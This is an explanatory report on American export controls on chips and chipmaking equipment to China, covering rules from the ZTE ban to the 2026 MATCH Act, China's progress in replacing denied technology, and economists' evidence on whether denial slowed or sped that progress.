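Suppose a South Korean company wants to sell a $5 million deposition machine, of a kind on the item list, to an advanced Chinese chip factory. American parts account for $1 million, or 20 percent, of the machine's value, so the 25 percent test does not apply. But its control unit contains chips, and almost every chip in the world is made in a factory that uses American equipment. Since December 2024, BIS has claimed authority over many kinds of chipmaking machine bound for China if they contain even one such chip. The Korean company therefore needs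 an American licence, which BIS would probably refuse.

BIS has no inspectors in a Korean port, but if the company ships the machine anyway, BIS can fine it or put it on the Entity List, which would force its American suppliers to stop sending parts and software. The company would risk its ability to build any machines for the sake of one $5 million sale. TSMC faced the same choice in 2020, when Huawei provided about 14 percent of its revenue. It stopped taking Huawei's orders because it could not run its factories without American tools. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million fine for selling drives from its overseas factories to Huawei.

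If a Dutch or Japanese company built the same machine at home, the December 2024 rule would exempt it. Those countries have their own controls, and their governments would decide whether to allow the sale.

### What each step tried to deny

| Date | Target | What Washington tried to deny | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | ZTE | All American goods and software | Lifted in July 2018 |
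| May 2019 | Huawei | American goods and software | In force, with some licences |
| May and August 2020 | Huawei | Chips made abroad with American tools or software | In force |
| October 2022 | All of China | AI chips, and tools and American staff for advanced factories | Tightened in 2023 |
| October 2023 | All of China | AI chips designed to pass the 2022 limits; more lithography machines | Partly relaxed for chips in 2026 |
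| December 2024 | All of China, and 140 newly listed organisations | HBM, more tools, and supplies to toolmakers and investment firms | In force |
| May 2025 | All of China | Chip-design software (EDA) | Lifted in July 2025 |

The ZTE ban began as a punishment after the company admitted selling American equipment to Iran and North Korea and then misled officials about disciplining the employees responsible. Without American chips and software, ZTE stopped most of its business within weeks. President Trump had the ban lifted after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board.

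After the United States added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, the company could still design chips and have TSMC make them in Taiwan, because the finished chips were not American products. In May 2020, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips Huawei designed, and in August to chips designed by other companies.

The October 2022 controls applied to the whole country instead of one company. Bradford, Li and Waxman, in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, compare them to dropping "an economic bomb on China". The controls covered chips that both scored at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023, BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance relative to a chip's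 area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored only about 2,400 but had roughly twice the A100's memory speed, making it more useful than its score implied.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. The rule applies to Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron, because the Korean factories use American equipment. But it mainly covered memory sold separately, so Nvidia could still sell H20 chips with HBM already attached.

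The same package put Wise Road Capital and JAC Capital on the Entity List. The two investment firms had bought the business that became Nexperia, and JAC had also bought Ampleon. BIS said they had helped the Chinese government acquire foreign chip companies to move those companies' capabilities to China. Losing access to American goods hardly affects an investment firm, because it buys few machines. The listing doesn't forbid anyone to accept a listed investor's money, but it may still obstruct takeovers, because a company needs a licence to send the investor any unpublished technical files that fall under BIS's authority.

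In May 2025, BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to obtain licences for sales of chip-design (EDA) software to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a deal over Chinese exports of rare earths. The restriction mainly showed that Washington could cut off Chinese chip designers' access to the software. It did little direct harm in those few weeks because the designers still had the software they had already installed.

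### Can Nvidia sell AI chips to China?

American policy on selling AI chips to China changed direction several times in 2025. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. In December, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200 if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds.

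The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formalized the policy in January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now reviews licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much as the H20. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit just above it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000 and still faces a presumption of denial.

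The exporter has to show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers have received 600,000 H200s, for example, Chinese customers can receive at most 300,000. The buyer must also check who uses the chips remotely.

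An independent American laboratory has to test samples of each shipment in the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the same chips still face a presumption of denial if the seller ships them to China from another country. Processors from TSMC's plants in Taiwan therefore have to be shipped to the United States before going to China. This route also lets the government collect its 25 percent as an import tariff, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

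Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the third quarter of its financial year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $30,000 per processor, that would be about 80,000 processors, nearly 40 times as many as DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed products, and its forecast included no further licensed sales. In early December 2026, BIS could still license H200s for China, but Nvidia was not supplying them.

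Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026, BIS began to require a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will sell large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. A centre that already does so has 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined performance score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s, at one data centre or a group of linked ones. DeepSeek trained its V3 model for about two months on 2,048 processors with the same score as the H200, so training on 760 would have taken about five months. The rule slows such training more than it prevents it, although larger models would take impractically long. BIS also reviews licence applications case by case and exempts systems that recommend products or videos.

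The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that chips were being diverted. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee he believed smuggling was happening.

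### Why Washington needs the Netherlands and Japan

American toolmakers can't deny China much if Chinese factories can buy similar machines elsewhere. In the earlier etching example, a buyer's costs rose roughly three times as much when Tokyo Electron withdrew as well. American companies also have good reason to resent a rule that sends their customers to foreign competitors.

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. After American lobbying, it did not renew an export licence in 2019, when SMIC had an EUV machine on order. Agreement on other machines took longer. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022 and reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023. Japan's controls took effect that July, and the Dutch ones in September. At first the Dutch controls left out two older immersion DUV models. Washington used its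 rules on foreign-made goods to stop ASML selling those models to advanced Chinese factories, and in 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing.

The largest remaining difference is servicing. American companies are not allowed to service machines in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* A ban on servicing would affect hundreds of lithography machines that China already owns.

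The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bill to close this gap, would require officials to identify chokepoints. A chipmaking machine would count as one unless China and other "countries of concern" made enough of the machines to meet 75 percent of their combined demand, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere found those machines at least as good as the market leader's. The second condition is hard to satisfy. Even if Chinese companies equipped most of China's factories with their own etching machines, etching would still be a chokepoint if TSMC preferred Lam's. The bill lists immersion DUV machines and tools for making HBM by name.

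The Senate version gives officials 150 days to persuade allied governments to adopt matching controls, and this deadline can be extended once by 90 days. If an ally refuses, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to that country's machines, even if they contain only a trace of American content. The department could also restrict the parts that ASML needs from San Diego and Connecticut. Factories in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

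CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, supports the bill as a way to close gaps in the controls. The Dutch government opposes it because it wants to decide its own export policy, and members of the Dutch parliament have backed the government, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML earns about a fifth of its revenue in China and says the bill would speed up Chinese toolmaking. The threat to cut off American parts would probably force ASML to comply, but would also give it a strong reason to find suppliers outside the United States.

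On 8 December 2026, congressional negotiators released an annual defence bill that includes the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to the Swedish technology site Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The Chip Security Act originally would have required AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and the AI Overwatch Act originally would have let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. The negotiated text may differ from these earlier versions, and both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

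### The Affiliates Rule and state-owned companies

A company on the Entity List can set up a subsidiary with a different name and order goods through it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to prevent this in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed companies. The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it under the trade truce with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. The table shows how the rule would work if it returned unchanged.

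| Who owns the company | Would the rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| Two listed companies, with 30 and 25 percent | Yes, because their stakes add up to 55 percent |
| An unlisted company with 60 percent and a listed one with 40 percent | No |
| A holding company with 50 percent, itself half-owned by a listed company | Yes |
| A state fund with 100 percent, if neither the fund nor its owners are listed | No |
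| A fund with 100 percent, whose listed manager owns 1 percent of the fund and unlisted investors the rest | No |

The third example shows that a listed company can bring another company under the rule by paying for only a quarter of it. In the last example, a listed manager controls all the votes but does not trigger the rule, because the rule counts only ownership. Putting a firm such as JAC Capital, which manages other people's money, on the Entity List would therefore not automatically restrict every company its funds own. Sellers are supposed to investigate further when a listed company holds a large minority stake in another company, but the stake alone does not bring that company under the rule.

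The rule also does not treat the Chinese state as a single owner. The December 2024 listings left out the Big Fund, so its combined stake of more than 23 percent in YMTC would not count toward listed ownership, although YMTC itself has been on the Entity List since 2022. BIS did list Piotech in December 2024, so the rule would cover its subsidiary Piotech Jianke, the bonding company that the Big Fund backs, as long as Piotech owned at least half of it. The state fund's 12.7 percent stake in the subsidiary would not count unless BIS listed that fund too.

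State ownership also makes the rule easier to avoid. Suppose a listed state company owns 55 percent of a toolmaker and sells 6 percent to an unlisted city fund. Its stake falls to 49 percent and the rule no longer applies, but the state as a whole owns as much of the toolmaker as before. BIS could respond by listing the city fund or the toolmaker itself, but officials would then have to keep tracing the ownership of thousands of companies, work the rule was meant to pass to exporters.

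### How strong is the military case?

The official reason for the controls is national security. In its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that advanced AI could help an adversary develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation.

The argument is weakest for chips inside weapons. Bradford and colleagues point out that the latest American stealth fighter still uses 90 nm chips from about twenty years ago in some systems, while a new phone may use 3 nm ones. Missiles and aircraft need reliable chips that can withstand heat and vibration, and China can already make many of these.

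The case is stronger for the computers that help design weapons or analyse intelligence. In 2021 BIS put the Chinese chip designer Phytium on the Entity List for supporting military supercomputing, after reports that its chips had helped simulate hypersonic flight. A year later, CSET researchers found 97 identifiable AI chips in public Chinese military purchase records, and nearly all were American designs. The records show that military buyers wanted American chips, but the visible purchases were small. A military laboratory that needs a few hundred processors can probably get them from smugglers or a civilian company, however strict the controls are.

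Restricting the whole country makes more sense if the danger comes from very large AI systems, because smugglers would struggle to supply hundreds of thousands of chips unnoticed. It also makes sense if any advanced civilian system could have military uses, as American officials believe. There is less public evidence for these claims than for the claim that Chinese military buyers want the chips. None of the public evidence measures how much the controls have reduced China's military power, though intelligence agencies may know more than they have published.

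Officials have also had economic aims. Bradford and colleagues write that the 2022 controls were also meant to deny China chips that power its wider economy. When the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed H200 sales in January 2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". A 25 percent payment does not reduce any danger the H200 poses in Chinese hands. The restrictions on who may use the chips address that danger more directly, but they depend on Chinese buyers reporting honestly.

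### Denial or bargaining?

The United States has used export controls both to keep China behind for as long as possible and to win concessions from it. Denying China a technology requires a control that lasts longer than China would take to replace that technology, which could be a decade for EDA or EUV. Washington can bargain only with controls it is willing to lift. The restrictions on ZTE and EDA ended in deals, and the Affiliates Rule is suspended as part of one.

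An American concession on chips is also harder to reverse than most Chinese concessions. Beijing can allow exports of a mineral one month and block them the next. Washington can block further sales of processors, but those already sold will keep working for years. Concessions on machines are easier to withdraw because buyers still need parts and service.

Bargaining also makes it harder to persuade allies. Washington asks the Netherlands to give up ASML's sales to China for security while taking a share of Nvidia's. The Dutch government might reasonably worry that the United States will trade away its own restrictions in the next round of talks and leave the Dutch ones in place.

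It is often unclear which aim a measure serves. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule on data centres came just before President Trump met Xi Jinping. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and the Treasury secretary was also a leading negotiator with China. The rule may therefore have been intended as something to trade in negotiations. But Congress was also pressing the administration to close the data-centre loophole, and that pressure could by itself explain the rule.

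Bradford and colleagues expect commercial and political pressure at home to restrain both governments. Pressure from American chip companies helped reopen sales in 2025, but in 2026 Congress pressed mostly for tighter controls. If the MATCH Act passes in a form close to the Senate's, the president will find it much harder to offer China immersion lithography machines in exchange for rare earths.

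## How far has China replaced what it was denied, and did denial speed this up?

By late 2026 Chinese companies could supply much of the equipment for making older chips, but China still made all its advanced chips on lithography machines from ASML. Chinese announcements can make the gap look smaller than it is, because a "breakthrough" may be a prototype, which proves only that a method works. It may also be a product that customers have tested and agreed to use, or one made in large numbers at a tolerable cost.

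| Technology | Prototype | Accepted by customers | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Makes light but no chips | No | No |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Yes | Testing began or was due in 2026 | No, about 5 machines planned for 2026 |
| Etching and deposition | Yes | Yes | Yes, over 40% of Chinese purchases |
| Inspection and measurement | Yes | Partly | Partly, 25% of Chinese purchases |
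| Chip-design software (EDA) | Incomplete for advanced digital chips | Yes, for analog chips and displays | Foreign firms still dominate |
| 7 nm logic chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, on imported lithography machines |
| HBM3E memory | Yes | Customers have samples | No, 20–30% of chips work |
| AI processors | Yes | Yes | Yes, but short of wafers and memory |

### Lithography

In July 2026, news that China had begun making its own immersion DUV machines cut ASML's market value by about $44 billion. The machines are made by Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that absorbed engineers from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), the company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for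 SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. The five planned for 2026 are less than 4 percent of the roughly 130 that ASML supplies in a typical year.

Reports differ on whether the machines have arrived. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says Aishengna had delivered the first five machines by the end of July, while The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report from the day before, describes the deliveries as planned. Either way, factories still have to test them. Each machine can reportedly make 28 nm chips with single exposures and 7 nm chips with repeated patterning, but nobody has published its speed or how accurately it lines up layers. It also relies on Japanese components, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), so Japan could probably stop production of the machine.

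SMEE's history is a reason for caution. It built a prototype 90 nm lithography machine in 2011 but has sold hardly any 90 nm machines. In 2023 one of its shareholders posted an announcement of a 28 nm machine, then promptly deleted it. That year a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use a domestic lithography machine in its factory.

China is much further behind in EUV lithography. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed a prototype in Shenzhen that fills almost an entire factory floor. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it partly from components of old ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts of lithography machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, largely because the team could not get mirrors as good as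 Zeiss's. The government aims to produce working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source that it said used 90 percent Chinese parts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The light sources in ASML's production machines reach about 600 watts. With the same optics and resist, a 15-watt machine would take 40 times as long to expose a wafer. A group in Harbin has reached around 100 watts with a different method. Korean specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. They suspect the publicity is meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that its controls are futile.

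The most careful public forecast, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026), compares China's progress with ASML's history. ASML took 12 to 14 years to get from demonstration machines like the one in Shenzhen to TSMC's commercial production of 5 nm chips. Adding that to 2025 gives 2037–39 for China. A second method adds the time the whole industry needed to the start date of China's national effort and gives 2038–44. The two methods give 2033–36 and 2032–38 for large-scale production of 7 nm chips with immersion DUV machines.

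The July news doesn't contradict this forecast, which already assumed that Yuliangsheng might have a 28 nm machine for sale in 2027. The hope of working EUV chips in 2030 doesn't contradict it either, because a few test chips are far easier to make than a profitable supply. But the forecast rests on ASML's experience alone, and Chinese engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked. If they moved twice as fast as ASML did, commercial EUV production would begin in 2031 or 2032.

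### Other equipment, materials and software

Chinese toolmakers have done much better outside lithography. They supplied 35 percent of the equipment that Chinese chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to industry association figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Their share passed 40 percent in etching and deposition but was only 18 percent in lithography, where they mostly supplied simple machines for older chips and packaging. The toolmaker Naura had more than four times as much revenue in the first nine months of 2025 as in all of 2020, and it became the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment.

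These shares cover only new purchases, not the many foreign machines already in Chinese factories. A machine also counts as Chinese even if it contains imported parts. In March 2026 the heads of Naura, YMTC and the EDA company Empyrean, together with a co-founder of SMIC, called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They were asking for more state support at the time, but Naura's chief had little reason to disparage the company's own products.

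Chinese factories also need foreign materials. Domestic producers have less than 1 percent of the market for the resists used in DUV lithography, according to AI Futures Project. A fully Chinese lithography machine would therefore be of little use if Japan stopped selling resist.

In EDA, Empyrean sells complete sets of tools for analog chips and display panels, and Huawei said in 2023 that it and its partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nm and above. Neither fully replaces the American software used to design the newest digital chips. In 2025 Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens still had more than 70 percent of the Chinese market, according to Chinese state media. Designers could use foreign tools for all but a few weeks that year, so they had less reason to switch than factories did.

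### Logic chips, memory and AI processors

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry making 7 nm-class chips in volume. Its newest version of the process packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, a process from 2020, without using EUV. It is well behind current processes in speed and efficiency, as Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, explains. Huawei uses it for the Kirin 9030 Pro phone processor, which launched in late 2025 and performed like the chip in a three-year-old Android flagship, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Lee (2026), in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

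SMIC earned a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8 percent of it in China. This is weak evidence of progress in advanced chips. According to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-owned Global Times, the company attributed the unexpectedly strong demand to products such as power-management, specialty memory and controller chips. AI servers need these chips, but most of the chips don't require a 7 nm process.

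CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with about a tenth of global revenue. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been much harder to make. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report from October that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E chips work, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. At a yield of 25 percent, CXMT has to make four chips for each one it can sell, 2.8 times as many as SK Hynix. In tests its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, which went into production in 2022.

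CXMT had sent samples to customers and expected to begin limited production by the end of 2026. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes small-scale production as already under way, possibly because the accounts differ on whether making samples counts as production. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that Huawei sells processors with its own brand of HBM but doesn't name the manufacturer, and that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November.

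Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers sell AI processors in volume, but some of these processors contained foreign-made components. When the research firm TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C in 2025, it found processor chips made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained the TSMC chips through an intermediary, despite the controls. Sales of the 910C therefore overstate what China could manufacture by itself.

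Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI processors that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's AI processors was close to 40 percent, twice the level of a year before.

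Chinese chip designers have more designs than they can get made. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than design. Memory is also scarce. In September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory became more expensive. That month Huawei also moved up the launch of its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, by nine months to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). The earlier launch will increase output only if Huawei can also get the wafers and memory.

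### Expensive failures

In 2017 a new company in Wuhan, HSMC, promised to build a 128 billion yuan factory (almost $20 billion) for 14 nm and later 7 nm chips. Its founders had no track record in chipmaking, but they won local government support and hired a former head of research at TSMC. HSMC bought an ASML DUV machine and pledged it, unused, to a bank as security for a 580 million yuan loan. The company ran out of money and never sold a chip. The local government took it over in 2020, and the company dismissed its staff early the next year.

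HSMC failed because it lacked cash and competent owners. Export controls did not cause the failure, because HSMC had the foreign machine it needed. The local officials who backed it had little experience with chips, and each new project offered them jobs and prestige.

Tsinghua Unigroup, the state-backed group that had wanted to buy Micron, failed on a larger scale. It borrowed heavily to buy companies and build factories, defaulted on its bonds in November 2020 and entered bankruptcy restructuring in 2021 with debts of around 200 billion yuan. A consortium led by Wise Road Capital and JAC Capital took it over for 60 billion yuan. Washington later put both investment firms on the Entity List. In 2025 a Chinese court gave Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

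YMTC, which Unigroup helped found, survived and became a serious competitor in flash memory. A fair account of Chinese chip policy has to include both Unigroup's debts and YMTC's success. A venture investor would also expect many failures, but would rarely let one borrower run up such large debts.

### Did denial give toolmakers their customers?

China's chipmaking capacity was growing well before the main American controls. Its share of the world's capacity for 300 mm wafers, the largest standard size, rose from 12 percent in 2014 to nearly a quarter in 2024, according to *China's Evolving Semiconductor Strategy* (Goodrich, 2024). Much of the new capacity makes mature chips on imported machines. State money and a large home market explain this growth better than denial does.

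The first phase of the Big Fund gave Chinese toolmakers only about 1.4 billion yuan ($200 million), and they still had only a tenth of the Chinese market around the time of the October 2022 controls. Three years later they had more than a third. If Chinese factories spent $40 billion on equipment in 2025, below the record $49.5 billion of 2024, the extra 25 percentage points of market share would have been worth $10 billion that year. If toolmakers spent 15 percent of that on research, it would come to $1.5 billion, more than seven times what the first phase had invested in them.

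New customers also gave the toolmakers production testing, which a fund could not. Engineers improve a machine by running thousands of wafers through it and finding out why some fail. Factories were reluctant to help because the one that tests a machine bears the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit. Suppose that testing a Chinese etching machine costs one factory 100 million yuan in lost production, and that the improved machine is later worth 60 million to each of five factories. The industry would gain 300 million for a cost of 100 million, but each factory would prefer to let another go first, since the one that runs the test ends up 40 million worse off. If Washington blocks the American machine, a factory that wants to expand has to test the Chinese one.

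Beijing could have solved the same problem by paying the first factory 40 million yuan or by ordering all of them to buy Chinese equipment. Since the end of 2025 it has done something close to the second, requiring factories that add capacity to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. If China would have introduced that rule anyway, American controls only brought it forward. But Chinese officials had complained for years about factories' preference for foreign suppliers without forcing them to change, so the controls probably made the rule easier to impose.

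Chinese lithography has progressed more slowly than etching or deposition, even though the Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Chinese factories could still buy many of ASML's DUV machines, and AI Futures Project notes that using these remained by far the best economic choice. Denying EUV machines therefore brought SMEE few customers for its simpler ones. Losing a foreign supplier helps domestic companies most when they already have a product that is nearly good enough.

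Denial can also cripple the companies it hits. Fujian Jinhua and CXMT were both young, state-backed DRAM makers when the United States put Jinhua on the Entity List in 2018, after accusing it of stealing Micron's technology. American equipment engineers left Jinhua's new factory, and production stalled. CXMT kept its access to most foreign machines and became the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. The comparison is imperfect because Jinhua also lost its Taiwanese partner, but it suggests that chipmakers have done better with foreign equipment than without it.

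This fits what people inside the EUV project told Reuters. They said the controls had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. The controls can reduce the number of chips China makes this year while increasing the number of Chinese machines it uses to make them.

SMIC has also gained sales from the controls. It ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices. James (2026) argues in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that American sanctions had given SMIC a captive market for AI chips. Sales to a captive market pay for new factories, but they also weaken the pressure to improve, since customers with no other supplier will accept low yields and high prices.

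### What economists have measured

No study has yet isolated by how many years the controls sped up or delayed China's progress in a particular chip technology. Economists have instead measured patents, sales and business relationships. Some of their results suggest that the controls sped up China's progress, and others suggest that they slowed it.

In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola, Mattoo and Timmis (2024) compared Chinese firms subject to American restrictions with other Chinese firms, before and after the restrictions began. The restricted firms went on to produce fewer and lower-quality patents, mainly because they worked less with American inventors. This is evidence against the simple view that denial makes its targets more inventive. But the paper measures the effects on restricted firms, and the toolmakers that gained customers were often those firms'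 suppliers. Patents also omit much of the practical knowledge that a factory needs.

The Napoleonic Wars provide cleaner evidence that a forced separation can help an industry. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) compares parts of the French Empire where the fighting raised the cost of trade with Britain by very different amounts, for reasons unrelated to their cotton industries. Mechanised cotton spinning grew more in the regions where that cost rose most, and the difference lasted after peace returned. French spinners already had working machines, so they are a better parallel for Chinese etching than for EUV.

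Research on subsidies offers little evidence that money alone was enough. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2023) examines companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges from 2007 to 2018. Subsidies tended to go to less productive firms and did not make them more productive later. The study covers all industries, though, and support for a chip company may take more than a decade to produce returns.

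Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* that government support has been vital to the chip industry's growth in many countries, and that China's subsidies were not unusually large for the size of its market. Their early estimates suggest that manufacturers learn less from their own production than people commonly believe, and that a good deal of knowledge crosses borders through customers, licences and joint research. On this evidence, cutting China off would slow its progress by closing those channels, while also helping Chinese toolmakers find buyers.

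The evidence suggests that denial raised sales of Chinese etching and deposition machines by a fairly large amount, and that it had a much smaller effect on lithography, which would have been very hard for China with or without controls. In advanced chips, denial has so far slowed China's progress more than it has sped it up.

### What the controls cost American sellers

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed study, compares American companies whose Chinese customers were restricted by Washington with similar firms whose customers were unaffected. After the restrictions, the affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent more than market movements would predict. The loss averaged $857 million per company and totaled $130 billion, which implies about 150 companies. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

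The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that the controls did not cover. They may have wanted to avoid the risk of a fine, or expected the controls to be extended to their other Chinese customers. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost business with customers in the United States or friendly countries. They did not measure how quickly Chinese customers improved their own technology, but they cited other evidence that China had promoted domestic innovation and bought from non-American suppliers.

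Later losses have been large in dollars but modest for the companies. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in early 2025 when Washington stopped sales of the H20, yet its revenue kept growing because other customers wanted more chips than it could supply. Applied Materials expected to lose $600–710 million in Chinese revenue in its 2026 financial year. In a 2020 study for the American chip industry, Boston Consulting Group predicted that a complete ban on sales to China would cost U.S. chip companies 37 percent of their revenue and force deep cuts in research. Washington never imposed a complete ban, and the AI boom then made up for much of the revenue the companies did lose, though the lost Chinese sales will matter more in the next slump.

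### Act now or wait?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia is the best-known advocate of the view that export controls waste a temporary advantage. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, likewise argued that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. On this view, a country should save its chokepoint for an emergency, because using it leads the target to develop substitutes.

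Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, took the opposite view in 2022, saying that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the timing argument more explicit in January 2025. He expected AI to surpass humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought controls could keep China from getting the millions of chips it would need to keep up. In that case, a delay of a few years would be valuable even if China eventually replaced everything it was denied. Huang and Amodei both have a commercial interest in the policy, since Nvidia sells chips to Chinese companies and Anthropic competes with them.

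An invented example shows what divides the two sides. Suppose that China needs 10 years to replace a machine if it can still buy the foreign one, and 6 years if it can't. If Washington waits until year 4, China has already done 40 percent of the work. The remaining 60 percent takes 3.6 years at the faster pace. In general, denial that starts in year t lasts

D = 6(1 − t/10) years.

| Policy | China has its own machine in | Years of denial | Years of sales |
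|---|---|---|---|
| Deny now | Year 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Deny in year 4 | Year 7.6 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Never deny | Year 10 | 0 | 10 |

Each year of waiting preserves a year of sales and gives up 0.6 years of denial. If every year matters equally, Washington should wait only when a year of sales is worth more than 0.6 years of denial. That comparison would have the same result every year, so Washington should either act at once or never. Acting at a later date makes sense only if some years matter more than others.

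If AI matters most in the first four years, a year of denial might be worth 3 points during that period and 1 point afterwards. Acting now is then worth 14 points (4 × 3 + 2 × 1), while waiting until year 4 is worth 3.6 points plus four years of sales. If AI instead matters most in years 4 to 8, acting now is worth 10 points (4 × 1 + 2 × 3) and waiting is worth 10.8, plus the same sales. Early controls therefore make more sense for someone who expects the decisive advances soon, while someone who expects them later has good reason to wait. AI's rapid progress since 2022 strengthens the case for early controls.

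The example overstates the benefit of waiting because it assumes that China works at its normal pace until denial begins. A government that expects to be cut off will hurry beforehand. If China works at the faster pace from the start, it will have done two-thirds of the job when denial begins in year 4, and denial will last only 2 years.

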